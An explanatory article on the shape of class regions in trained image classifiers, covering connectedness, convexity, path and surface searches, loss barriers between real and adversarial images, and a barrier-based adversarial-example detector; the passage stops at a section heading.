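# The shape of class regions in trained classifiers: connectedness, boundary curvature and semantic coherence

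## Class regions, decision boundaries and the questions asked about their shape

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Most are neural networks, which compute the label through a series of arithmetic steps called layers. Training adjusts the numbers used in these steps until the network labels a large set of example pictures correctly. The trained network labels every possible input, including inputs unlike any of the examples, so it divides the space of all inputs into regions, one for each label. Researchers call such a region a class region, decision region or classification region, and they call the surface between two regions a decision boundary.

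Interest in the shape of these regions grew after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a change almost too small to see could alter the label of every image tried, which meant that the boundary ran very close to ordinary images. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) then studied the regions as geometric objects. It reported that the regions appear to be connected, and that the boundary near an image is flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. The work appeared at a computer-vision conference in 2018 as *Empirical Study of the Topology and Geometry of Deep Networks*.

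### From a picture to a region

A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers in total. Listed in a fixed order, they are the coordinates of one point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, called the input space. This image size is common for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Images in CIFAR-10, a smaller collection with ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels and have 3,072 coordinates each. The distance between two images in the input space is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates.

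For an input $x$ the network computes one score $f_k(x)$, also called a logit, for each label $k$. The label it returns is the one with the highest score:

$$\hat{k}(x) = \operatorname{argmax}_k f_k(x).$$

Many networks convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. This keeps the scores in the same order, so the label does not change. The class region of label $i$ is the set of all inputs $x$ for which $f_i(x)$ exceeds every other score.

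The boundary between two neighbouring regions $i$ and $j$ consists of inputs where the two scores tie. Fawzi and colleagues describe it through the logit difference $F(x) = f_i(x) - f_j(x)$, which is positive in region $i$, negative in region $j$ and zero on the boundary. $F$ can also be zero where a third label scores higher than both, but those inputs are not part of the boundary.

The boundary has one dimension fewer than the space around it, so it is a curve in a plane, a surface in three-dimensional space, and 150,527-dimensional in the space containing the panda picture. The shortest step from a picture to the boundary is called the picture's minimal perturbation, and its length is the picture's distance to the boundary. This step meets the boundary at a right angle.

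### Connected, simply connected, convex

Three properties describe the region as a whole. A region is path-connected if any two of its points can be joined by a continuous path inside it. It is simply connected if, in addition, every closed loop inside it can shrink to a point without leaving it. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2026) uses an equivalent form of the second condition that is easier to test: every loop must be the boundary of a disc-like surface inside the region. A region is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points $x$ and $y$, that is, every mixture $t x + (1-t) y$ with $t$ between 0 and 1.

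| Figure | Path-connected | Simply connected | Convex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | yes | yes | yes |
| L shape | yes | yes | no |
| Ring | yes | no | no |
| Two separate discs | no | no | no |

The L shape is not convex because the segment between the tips of its arms crosses the empty corner. In the ring, a loop around the hole cannot shrink to a point without leaving the ring. Convexity implies the other two properties, since any loop in a convex region can shrink along straight lines to any point on the loop.

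Even in a space of 150,528 dimensions, a region can contain loops that cannot be shrunk to a point. Swaminathan and Akgün give an example that works in any number of dimensions from two up: the whole space minus a flat subspace with two fewer dimensions. In three dimensions, the removed subspace is an infinitely long straight line. The remaining space is path-connected, but a loop around the line cannot shrink to a point without crossing it. Removing a single point from three-dimensional space does not trap a loop, because the loop can slide around the point. A "hole" in this sense is therefore a gap that can trap a loop, which excludes some cavities.

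Curvature describes how the boundary bends at a given point. The surface of a pipe is straight along its length but curved around it, so a single number cannot describe how it bends. A boundary in input space has thousands of directions in which it could bend. It can curve around a nearby input image, as a sphere curves around a point inside it, or bulge towards it, as a sphere does towards a point outside.

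### One adversarial example

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy demonstrated the closeness of the boundary on a single ImageNet picture and a network called GoogLeNet. Their paper, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), sets out the recipe in one line. For each coordinate of the picture, work out whether raising it or lowering it would increase the network's training error. Then move every coordinate by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

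$$\eta = \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the training error, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $y$ the correct label. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet gave the altered picture a different label, although it looks the same as the original. The two pictures are points close together in input space, on opposite sides of a decision boundary.

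Such an input is called an adversarial example, a term that Szegedy and colleagues introduced. They demonstrated the effect on a different network, AlexNet, making it classify randomly chosen photographs as "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 grey steps. Researchers still study the problem, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with a panda image whose slightly altered copy a network misclassifies.

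The number of coordinates is part of the explanation. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average absolute value $m$. Moving every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ even though no pixel moves by more than $\epsilon$. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. For a picture with 150,528 coordinates, shifting each one by one grey step in the harmful direction moves the picture a Euclidean distance of about 388 grey steps.

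### The same region in two spaces

A network turns pixels into scores layer by layer, and the list of numbers that an inner layer outputs is a point in that layer's feature space. A class region therefore has a counterpart in every feature space, and the counterpart can have a quite different shape. In the last feature space, the counterpart is convex whatever the network has learned.

The reason lies in the final layer, which in most classifiers is linear: it computes each score as $w_k \cdot z + b_k$, where $z$ is the point in the last feature space and the weights $w_k$ and offset $b_k$ belong to label $k$. Label $j$ beats label $k$ exactly when

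$$(w_j - w_k) \cdot z + (b_j - b_k) > 0.$$

This inequality holds on a half-space, the set of points on one side of a flat surface. Label $j$ must score higher than every other label, so its region is the intersection of one half-space per competing label. Half-spaces are convex, and any intersection of convex sets is convex, so the region is convex too. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) prove this in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* by following a straight segment between two points in the region. Each score changes linearly along the segment, so if label $j$ has the highest score at both ends, it has the highest score all the way along. The intersection can also be empty, in which case no input gets the label. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) is about such labels and derives the same half-spaces from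 the softmax probabilities.

The proof does not carry over to input space, and a very small network provides a counterexample. Suppose the input is a single number $x$ and the hidden layer computes two features, $u = \max(x, 0)$ and $v = \max(-x, 0)$. Label A has the score $u + v$, and label B has the constant score 1. In the plane of $u$ and $v$, label A has the higher score everywhere above the line $u + v = 1$, and this region is a half-plane, which is convex. But $u + v = |x|$, so label A's region in input space consists of two separate pieces, $x > 1$ and $x < -1$.

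The half-plane contains straight segments between the pieces, such as the one from (2, 0) to (0, 2), but no input produces the features at that segment's midpoint, (1, 1). Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, illustrate the same problem with a layer that maps a one-dimensional input onto a diagonal line in the plane. A connected set in that plane can meet the line in two separate places, in which case the inputs that the layer maps into the set form separate groups.

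Larger networks built from the ReLU function, $\max(x, 0)$, behave like the toy network. They divide input space into many flat-sided cells and act as a linear function within each. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) explains that comparing the scores divides each cell again, so a class region is a union of convex polyhedra. The union itself may not be convex, and it may have holes or consist of separate pieces.

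Findings about convexity are easy to misread when the space isn't specified. Tětková and colleagues took pairs of inputs with the same predicted label, placed ten evenly spaced points on the segment between their features at a given layer, passed those points through the rest of the network, and counted how many kept the label. They found approximate convexity throughout models of images, sound, text and other data. *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025) is their university's announcement of the journal version. Fawzi and colleagues mixed ImageNet pictures in input space and found that mixtures of five or more from one region usually fell outside it. The two findings are compatible because they concern different spaces.

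Even within one feature space, the answer depends on what counts as straight. Tětková and colleagues also tested paths that go from one data point to a neighbouring one, instead of straight segments. On these paths the last layer scored below 100 per cent, in some cases well below, although the theorem guarantees a perfect score for straight segments.

### Which inputs count

Filling the 150,528 coordinates of input space with random values almost always produces an image like the static on an untuned television. A standard classifier has no "none of these" label, so it assigns even static to one of its classes. The region for "panda" may therefore consist mostly of arrays of numbers that a person would not recognise as pictures of anything.

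Researchers set different limits on the inputs they consider. Swaminathan and Akgün define the regions on all arrays of real numbers, including arrays with values that no image file could hold. Szegedy and colleagues allowed only pixel values between 0 and 1 when searching for adversarial examples. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) gives the general form of such a restriction, which is to study only the part of the class region that lies in a chosen set $K$ of admissible inputs.

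The choice of $K$ can change the result. Shrinking $K$ can only increase the distance to the boundary or leave it unchanged, since fewer label-changing inputs remain. It can also split a connected region or make a disconnected one connected. For example, a narrow strip across the middle of a ring contains two separate pieces of the ring, while a window around one of two separate discs contains a single piece.

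The set of valid pixel arrays is convex, so the line segment between two images stays inside it, but the set of natural images is not convex. The midpoint between two photographs of different pandas is a double exposure, which is a valid array but not something a camera would ordinarily produce. No one has a formula for the set of natural images, and a path through valid arrays is no evidence of a path through photographs. The images that 8-bit files can store are isolated points on a grid, with no continuous path between any two of them, so the topological properties make sense only if the values between grid points are also included.

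### What the measurements are for

Most measurements of class regions address one of three questions. The first is whether the region is connected and, if so, whether it has holes. The second is how far the boundary lies from real images, in how many directions, and how sharply it bends near them. The third is whether the members of the region share a meaning that matches the class label.

Whether a class region is connected has very little bearing on how far its points are from the decision boundary. A region can be connected even though no point in it is far from the boundary. This can happen even in the simplest classifiers, which apply a single linear layer directly to the pixels. Their input space is also the last feature space, so every class region is convex, and therefore connected and free of holes.

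Szegedy and colleagues attacked linear classifiers trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and measured the average distortion needed to make them misclassify every training image. With light regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the distortion was 0.062 on the scale from 0 to 1, only slightly more than the 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers. A very heavy penalty raised the figure to 0.14, but the classifier then mislabelled 20 per cent of unaltered test digits.

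Goodfellow and colleagues obtained a similar result with just two classes, 3s and 7s, where each region is a half-space and the boundary is flat. The error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent when they shifted each pixel by 0.25. So a region can be in one piece, and even convex, while its boundary lies close to almost every image in it.

Semantic coherence needs separate evidence. The unbounded half-space of 3s contains not only handwritten 3s but also arrays with pixel values in the millions and endless varieties of static, and the straight line from any of these to a handwritten 3 stays inside the region.

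## How to test whether two inputs of one class are joined by a path

The straight line between two inputs of one class may leave the class region in a deep network, unlike in a linear classifier. A bent path may still stay inside the region, but experimenters have to search for one. A region contains infinitely many pairs of points, so they sample pairs and try to build a path for each.

### The midpoint algorithm

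Fawzi and colleagues built their paths from straight pieces that meet at a series of anchor points. Their algorithm starts from two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ with the same predicted label and works as follows:

1. Compute the midpoint $x_m = (x_1 + x_2)/2$.
2. If the network gives $x_m$ a different label, move it by the smallest change that restores the label.
3. Sample points along the two pieces from $x_1$ to $x_m$ and from $x_m$ to $x_2$. If every sampled point has the label, return this path.
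4. Otherwise, run the whole procedure on $x_1$ and $x_m$, run it again on $x_m$ and $x_2$, and join the two results.

The change in step 2 is

$$r = \operatorname{argmin}_{r'} \|r'\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x_m + r') = \hat{k}(x_1).$$

If the midpoint already has the right label, the algorithm leaves it in place, and step 3 checks the original straight segment. If the segment passes, the algorithm returns it as the path.

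No formula gives the smallest change for a deep network, so step 2 has to be approximated. For this kind of repair, Swaminathan and Akgün adapted DeepFool, a method for finding small perturbations that change the label. Their version treats the scores as linear around the current point, moves to where the wanted label would then have the highest score, and repeats this up to 50 times. Ten rounds of bisection then bring the point back towards the boundary while keeping the wanted label. The point ends up near the boundary, but not necessarily at the part of it closest to where the point started.

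### An example in the plane

Suppose the class region is the whole plane except for a disc of radius 1 centred at (0, −0.2), and the two inputs are (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The straight segment between them crosses the disc. Suppose also that a repair moves a point directly away from the disc's centre to a distance of 1.05, slightly beyond the edge.

| Straight piece | Midpoint | Distance from the disc's centre | Result |
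|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) to (2, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.20 | Wrong label. The repair moves it to (0, 0.85), but both new pieces still clip the disc. |
| (−2, 0) to (0, 0.85) | (−1, 0.43) | 1.18 | Right label, so it stays. The piece from here to (0, 0.85) still clips the disc. |
| (−1, 0.43) to (0, 0.85) | (−0.5, 0.64) | 0.98 | Wrong label. The repair moves it to (−0.54, 0.70), and both new pieces are clear. |

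The right half mirrors the left. The path passes above the disc and is about 9 per cent longer than the straight segment. The algorithm also halves the piece from (−2, 0) to (−1, 0.43), even though it already avoided the disc, which adds an anchor point without changing the path. A second path passes below the disc, and together the two form a loop around a hole that a search for paths cannot detect.

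The repair has to overshoot slightly here. If it put each point exactly on the disc's edge, the straight piece between two neighbouring repaired points would be a chord of the disc, and every point sampled on it would have the wrong label. Halving the piece would only produce shorter chords, so the algorithm would never finish.

### When the search fails

Suppose we now replace the disc with a vertical wall, one unit thick and 20 units long, between the two inputs. The region is still path-connected, because a path can go around either end of the wall. But the midpoint (0, 0) is half a unit from the sides of the wall and ten units from its ends, so the repair moves it sideways. After a few more steps, the algorithm has one anchor on each side of the wall. Their midpoint is in the middle of the wall again, and the algorithm repeats the same repair forever.

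If the wall were infinitely long, the two inputs would lie in separate pieces of the region, but the algorithm would go through the same steps. A failed search therefore doesn't show whether the region is disconnected or the path needs a long detour, though a path that passes the check is evidence of a connection. Fawzi and colleagues' published pseudocode sets no limit on the number of halvings, so anyone who uses it has to add one and should count searches that reach it as unresolved.

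Tests that only follow straight lines can also miss a connection between two inputs. *Neural Expansion* (2026) tracks the prediction of a small fully connected network trained on MNIST along lines from training images to test images of the same true class. Its "generalization interval" is how far along the line the prediction stays unchanged, on a scale where the test image is at 1. For some pairs of 6s the interval exceeded 1, so the prediction stayed the same all the way to the test image. For others it was below 1, and the prediction changed several times. The paper associates these changes with fragmented class regions, but they show only that the straight line leaves the region. The two 6s could still be joined by a bent path, which this test does not look for.

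### Three thousand pairs on CaffeNet

Fawzi and colleagues ran their algorithm on CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, with 1,000 pairs of inputs in each of three settings:

- two images from the ImageNet validation set, which consists of photographs kept out of training;
- a validation image and an adversarial example, which was a photograph with a different predicted label plus a perturbation that gave it the first image's label;
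- a validation image and an array of random noise, scaled to the typical length of an image vector and perturbed in the same way.

The two inputs only had to share a predicted label, which could be wrong. In one illustration, the network classifies four inputs as "puma", including one that is random noise.

The algorithm found a path every time. On average, the paths had about ten anchor points and were only 1.0001 times as long as the straight distance. If all of the extra length came from a single bend halfway along, the bend would be displaced sideways by about 0.7 per cent of the distance between the two inputs, or roughly half a grey step for images that differ by 80 grey steps per coordinate. The detours were still needed. In one example with two photographs, the straight segment crossed four other class regions, while the repaired path stayed in the right one. *Empirical study of the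 topology and geometry of deep networks (Supplementary material)* compares straight and repaired paths for all three settings.

Fawzi and colleagues also tried three deeper networks, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, and report similar results, but they give figures only for CaffeNet.

If all 1,000 pairs succeed and the draws are independent, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.3 per cent of pairs drawn in the same way would fail. But ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so this is only about one pair per label. The result is therefore weak evidence about any single class region, though it is strong evidence about the classifier as a whole. The test would also miss a separate piece of a region if none of the sampled inputs fell inside it.

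### Between the sampled points

Fawzi and colleagues wrote in their 2017 preprint that a continuous path "always exists". In the 2018 version, they wrote only that the evidence "hints" at this, and acknowledged in a footnote that their method gives no formal certificate, because the boundary could meander between neighbouring sampled points. The points were 10,000 times closer together than the two original inputs. They called this spacing conservative, especially for networks trained with weight decay or another technique that limits the curvature of the boundary.

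The points need to be closer together where the label's logit leads by less. Suppose that at two neighbouring points the label's logit exceeds every other logit by at least $m$, and that no logit difference can change by more than $L$ per unit of distance. If the points are less than $2m/L$ apart, the label keeps its lead everywhere on the segment between them. At a repaired anchor the label has only just taken the lead, so $m$ is close to zero and the required spacing is too. The check is therefore least reliable near the anchors that the algorithm has moved.

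Networks built only from linear layers and ReLUs allow an exact check of whether a straight segment between two inputs stays in their class region. Along the segment, each class score is piecewise linear with a finite number of breakpoints. If the label has the highest score at two consecutive breakpoints, it has the highest score everywhere between them, for the same reason that class regions are convex in the last feature space. The whole segment therefore lies in the region, up to rounding error, if the label has the highest score at both inputs and at every breakpoint of every score.

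Checking only sampled points can miss wrong labels between them. Swaminathan and Akgün filled loops with surfaces made of small patches, then rechecked two finished surfaces on a finer grid. They found the wrong label at six of 8,450 points. All six were in patches that the program had accepted because they were small, after checking only their corners.

### Connected but not convex

The regions are not convex, even though the paths are nearly straight. Fawzi and colleagues tested this by taking $k$ validation images from one class region, averaging them with random positive weights that summed to one, and recording whether the result kept the label. Averages of two images kept it about 80 per cent of the time. The proportion fell as $k$ grew, and averages of five or more usually had a different label.

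If the region were convex, every one of these mixtures would keep the label, since a mixture of five images can be built from successive mixtures of two. The failures among mixtures of two already rule out convexity. Most mixtures of many images from a class region fall outside it, even though the images themselves can be joined by almost straight paths.

The 80 per cent figure is a share of mixtures, not of pairs of images. It could mean that four-fifths of the segments were entirely inside the region, or that every segment had a fifth of its length outside. Convexity scores based on averages have the same ambiguity, including the one that Tětková and colleagues computed from ten points per segment. *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-scale Audio Visual Learning* (2022) applies such a score to a classifier of sound and video. It draws 2,000 random mixtures of two points from one class, in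 feature space rather than input space, and measures the class's convexity as the fraction that keep the label.

### Lowering a loss barrier

The test can also use the classifier's loss instead of its label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the softmax probability of the chosen label. A loss of 0.001 means a probability of 99.9 per cent, and a loss of 2.3 means about 10 per cent. The loss often rises and then falls again along the straight line between two confidently classified inputs. This rise is called a loss barrier.

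Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, look for a way around the barrier. They took the idea from research on networks' parameters, which had found that separately trained networks can often be connected by a path of parameter settings with low loss. In their version the network stays fixed and the input changes. For two ImageNet photographs A and C that GoogLeNet classifies with a loss of about 0.0001 or less, the procedure is:

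1. Compute the loss at 1,000 evenly spaced points on the line from A to C, and take the point B where it is highest.
2. Change B by gradient descent to lower its loss, moving only within the hyperplane through B at right angles to the line. This takes 1,024 steps and produces a new point B′.
3. Compute the loss at 500 points along the path from A to B′ to C. If it stays below 0.001, accept the path.
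4. Otherwise, repeat the procedure on each piece that still has a barrier.

The hyperplane stops B from moving back along the line towards A or C, which could lower its loss but would leave the barrier in place. Two penalties also keep B′ close to B and discourage sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. B′ looks almost the same as B, and the largest pixel value in the difference between them is 1 to 5 per cent of the largest in the original image.

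A path with low loss is stronger evidence than one that only keeps the label. Where the loss is below 0.001, the label's softmax probability is at least 999 times any other, so its score is higher by at least 6.9 ($\ln 999 \approx 6.9$). A lead that large is unlikely to vanish between sampled points. A path can cross a loss barrier without changing label, because with 1,000 classes a label with a probability of 10 per cent can still have the highest score.

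In *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, Gu and Borovykh (2023) used a third method, the nudged elastic band, which comes from simulations of molecules and solids. It places a row of points on the straight line between the two inputs and moves them all at once. The gradient of the loss pushes each point towards lower loss, while imaginary springs between neighbours keep the points roughly evenly spaced. Gu and Borovykh tested 25 pairs of CIFAR-10 images of the same true class on the 50-layer network ResNet50. The straight line kept the label for 19 pairs, and the elastic band found a curved path for the other six.

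They repeated the test in feature space. In the last layer, all 25 straight lines kept the label, as the convexity theorem requires when both ends have it. In an early inner layer, only 14 did, fewer than in input space, and the other 11 pairs needed a curved path. Class regions do not seem to become steadily more convex from one layer to the next. However, the sample is small. Even with no failures in 25 pairs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 11 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

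### Barriers between real and adversarial images

Vrabel and colleagues found that paths to adversarial examples are harder to build. They altered a photograph of a revolver until GoogLeNet classified it as a golf ball, then tried to join it to a real photograph of a golf ball. After one round of lowering the barrier, smaller barriers remained on both halves of the path, still well above the limit of 0.001. Repeating the procedure on each half removed them and connected the two images, but the path had more bends.

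To compare the barriers on a larger scale, they selected seven pairs of real images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and discarded the two whose images differed most in loss, which left 5,000 pairs. They made another 5,000 pairs, each with a real image and an adversarial example based on a photograph from a different class. They then measured the loss along the straight line between the two images in each pair, without trying to lower it.

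| Loss on the straight line | Two real images | Real and adversarial image |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value, mean | 2.27 | 5.82 |
| Highest value, median | 1.79 | 5.99 |
| Rise above the worse end, mean | 1.00 | 5.19 |
| Rise above the worse end, median | 0.47 | 5.30 |

The rise in loss is a better measure of the barrier than the highest loss, which includes any loss the images started with. In the pairs of real images, the image with the higher loss had an average loss of 1.27, so GoogLeNet failed to classify many of these photographs with confidence. Using the rise makes the contrast larger, and the mean barrier to an adversarial example is about five times the mean barrier between real images.

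In the conference version of *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that adversarial examples lie nearer the edge of the set of low-loss inputs because they started as images of another class. The barrier may also come partly from what the pictures show, since a golf ball and a revolver look less alike than two golf balls. Testing an adversarial pattern added to a photograph that already shows a golf ball would help to separate the two explanations.

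### Using the barrier to detect attacks

Vrabel and colleagues use the difference to detect adversarial examples. For each class, they choose one reference image with a low loss. When a new image arrives, they record the loss along a straight line from it to the reference image of its predicted class. A second classifier takes this loss curve and the network's scores for the new image, sorted by size, and classifies the image as adversarial or not.

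They evaluated the detector on VGG-16, a 16-layer network, using an existing benchmark with five other detectors and five attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats it in small steps, and projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same from a random starting point near the original image. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack look for a very small change that alters the label. The table gives the percentage of images that each detector classified correctly. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

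| Attack | Barrier detector, CIFAR-10 | Best other detector, CIFAR-10 | Barrier detector, CIFAR-100 | Best other detector, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.8 | 99.6 | 67.3 | 99.5 |
| BIM | 95.2 | 99.2 | 84.3 | 97.1 |
| PGD | 91.8 | 98.3 | 88.9 | 97.0 |
| DeepFool | 91.4 | 86.1 | 86.8 | 89.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 93.7 | 86.8 | 92.9 | 89.0 |

The barrier detector did badly on FGSM, the simplest of the five attacks, and trailed the best alternative on BIM and PGD. Vrabel and colleagues explain that these three attacks only raise the loss of the correct class, while DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner also lower the loss of a particular wrong class, which produces a more distinct barrier. On those two attacks, the barrier detector outperformed the others in three of four comparisons. The exception was DeepFool on CIFAR-100, where an older detector based on the Mahalanobis distance did better,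 although Vrabel and colleagues say their detector outperformed the others on both attacks.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the barrier detector, which used one classifier for all attacks while the other detectors had settings tuned to each attack. But none of the five attacks was designed to evade the barrier detector, and Vrabel and colleagues note that attacks adapted to a defence can easily defeat most existing defences. An attacker who knew how the detector worked could try to lower the loss along the whole line to the reference image, which the benchmark does not test.

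### Newer networks and other kinds of data

The original experiment used networks from 2012 to 2015, but later tests on newer designs support its findings. Vrabel and colleagues report consistent results for a Vision Transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them with the attention mechanism used in language models, and for three smaller networks trained on CIFAR-10. They also built low-loss paths in an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the connectedness comes from training.

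The largest replication is a by-product of work on loops. Swaminathan and Akgün used the algorithm of Fawzi and colleagues to join four images of one predicted class into a closed loop. They did this for 1,000 labels on each of six ImageNet networks, including two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T) and a recent convolutional network (ConvNeXt-Tiny). Every loop in the final collection passed their checks. Each loop has four sides, so the 6,000 loops contain 24,000 paths, or at least four per label on each network, compared with about one in the original experiment.

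These paths are not independent, because neighbouring sides of a loop share a corner. The images aren't a random sample either, because Swaminathan and Akgün took the first four that the network assigned to each label and kept an image only if its label was the same after saving and reloading it. This filter removes images so close to the boundary that rounding their pixel values changes the label.

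There is much less evidence for other kinds of data than for images. Vrabel and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they point out that their method needs a continuous input space. Text consists of discrete tokens, such as words or parts of words, with no continuous path between them. One could instead search for paths between the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network, but most points on such a path would not correspond to any text.

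### The repair is an adversarial perturbation

The formula in step 2 of the midpoint algorithm defines the smallest change that gives an input a chosen label, which is a minimal targeted adversarial perturbation. The algorithm therefore makes an adversarial example every time it repairs a midpoint. Vrabel and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance in their own method, and Gu and Borovykh remark that images with the wrong label on the straight line look much like their replacements on the curved path.

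The midpoint of a straight path between two photographs of pumas is a double exposure, which the network may label as something else. The repair adds a faint pattern to this image, and the network then labels it "puma". The repaired path stays in the class region, but part of it is labelled "puma" only because of a pattern that a person would not notice. The region may be connected there only because label-changing perturbations are so easy to find.

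The adversarial and noise settings of the CaffeNet experiment test whether a path depends on a visible similarity between the two inputs. If it did, joining a photograph of a puma to noise altered to be classified as a puma should have been harder than joining it to another photograph of a puma. But the algorithm found a path for every pair in all three settings, and in each setting the paths needed about ten anchor points and were almost as short as a straight line.

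The height of the barrier is more informative than the existence of a path, since barriers were on average much higher for adversarial images. However, the height does not reliably identify inputs that lack the class's visible features. Vrabel and colleagues also generated two artificial images that GoogLeNet classified as golf balls with almost no loss. One partly resembled a golf ball, and the other was a fine-grained pattern with no recognisable object. A single round of optimisation found a path between them with almost no loss at any point.

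## How to test a region for holes

To test a class region for holes, we take a loop inside it and try to build a surface that fills the loop without leaving the region. Two paths that pass a hole on opposite sides form a loop around it. Without the hole, one path could slide across to the other with its ends fixed, sweeping out a surface that fills the loop. A search for paths cannot reveal a hole, because a hole does not cut any two points off from each other.

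A loop can get caught on an obstacle even in a space of 150,528 dimensions. This can happen when a flat subspace of two fewer dimensions is removed from the space, and Swaminathan and Akgün explain why. We can choose coordinates so that the removed subspace is where the first two coordinates, $u$ and $v$, are both zero. We then shrink all the other coordinates to zero and slide the point $(u, v)$ straight towards or away from the origin until it is at distance 1. No point crosses the removed subspace on the way, and the remaining space ends up squeezed onto a circle. A loop that winds once around this circle cannot shrink to a point, however many other coordinates there were.

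Neural network architecture does not rule out holes in class regions. *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) credits Bianchini and Scarselli with showing in 2014 that deep networks can produce regions with exponentially more pieces and holes, counted together, than networks with one hidden layer. It extends their result to ReLU networks. These theorems describe what networks can represent, so experiments are needed to find out whether trained classifiers have such holes.

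### Filling a loop with a surface

Swaminathan and Akgün start with four images that have the same predicted label. They join them into a loop with the path search of Fawzi and colleagues and keep its four sides fixed from then on. The surface is a mesh of four-cornered patches. If the corners of a patch, in order around its edge, are the images $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$, the patch consists of the weighted averages

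$$(1-t)\,\big[A + s(B - A)\big] + t\,\big[D + s(C - D)\big],$$

where $s$ and $t$ run from 0 to 1. The number $s$ sets how far to go along two opposite edges, and $t$ how far to go across from one to the other. The first patch has the four original images as its corners. The program then works as follows:

1. If all four corners of a patch have the right label and no two are further apart than a threshold $\tau$, accept the patch without looking inside it.
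2. If the patch is larger, classify a grid of points on it, and accept it if they all have the right label.
3. Otherwise, split the patch into four by adding a point at its centre and one on each edge. New points on the loop come from its fixed sides, and the others start as averages of the corners around them.
4. If a new point inside the loop has the wrong label, repair it with a small perturbation, as in the path search.
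5. Repeat the procedure on the new patches, for up to 14 rounds of splitting.

If the program reaches the limit with patches that still fail both checks, the loop counts as unresolved. The grid on the first patch has at least 129 × 129 = 16,641 points, so running the classifier accounts for most of the computation. The median loop took between 13 and 35 minutes, depending on the network.

The threshold $\tau$ limits the root-mean-square difference between two images, with a weight for each colour channel, to half a grey level per pixel. Changing every pixel value by one grey level gives a distance of 1. Because the distance is an average over 150,528 values, two images half a grey level apart could differ by about 194 levels in a single value and agree everywhere else. A patch of this size can also contain another label, since the panda picture changed label after a shift of only one grey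 level per coordinate.

### Six thousand loops

Swaminathan and Akgün tested one loop for each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels on each of six pretrained networks. The program filled all 6,000 loops, each in at most ten rounds of splitting.

| Network | Loops accepted without splitting | Mean number of patches |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 15.9% | 15,644 |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.5% | 24,248 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 8.4% | 21,188 |
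| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 38.6% | 5,198 |
| ViT-B/16 | 27.9% | 6,799 |
| Swin-T | 41.5% | 4,462 |

The first run returned 5,939 surfaces. Another 37 loops had an unsuitable corner image, which Swaminathan and Akgün replaced, and 24 had no saved output, so they reran those. They count none of these 61 cases as a failure to fill a loop.

A few difficult loops raise the averages. For Swin-T, the median in the first run was about 360 patches, less than a tenth of the mean. The number of patches also depends on the order of the corners. Four images can form three loops, and Swaminathan and Akgün tried all three for 200 labels on ConvNeXt-Tiny and 200 on Swin-T. The program filled all 800 additional loops, but for roughly one label in five, the order determined whether the first patch needed splitting. The number of patches is therefore a poor measure of how complicated a class region is.

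The distance between the images in input space seems to matter little. In a separate test of 135 loops on ResNet-50, the program filled every loop, and the number of patches had almost no correlation with this distance. Loops whose corners were far apart in feature space needed more patches, but many of those corners were also close to the decision boundary, so the test cannot separate the effect of feature distance from that of closeness to the boundary.

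The repairs were very small. In three surfaces that Swaminathan and Akgün reconstructed, every new point ended up within 0.05 grey levels per pixel of the average at which it started. As in the path search, a faint pattern was enough to restore the label.

Accepted patches can still contain wrong labels. Rechecking 8,450 points found six errors, all on one of the two surfaces. That surface had 14,161 patches but only 4,225 test points, or fewer than one for every three patches. Cracks can also open where a large patch meets smaller ones, because a repair can move a corner of the small patches off the large patch's straight edge. The widest crack in the three reconstructed surfaces was about a millionth of $\tau$.

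A finer mesh takes much more computation. Swaminathan and Akgün compared 112 loops that the program had filled at four thresholds. Reducing $\tau$ from 1 to 0.125 grey levels raised the average number of patches from 820 to 29,514. The perfect success rate applies only to the default threshold. At the other three, the program filled the loop in 575 of 588 attempts and could not repair a point in the other 13. Those 13 attempts count as failures, but they do not prove that there is a hole.

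### A region with a known hole

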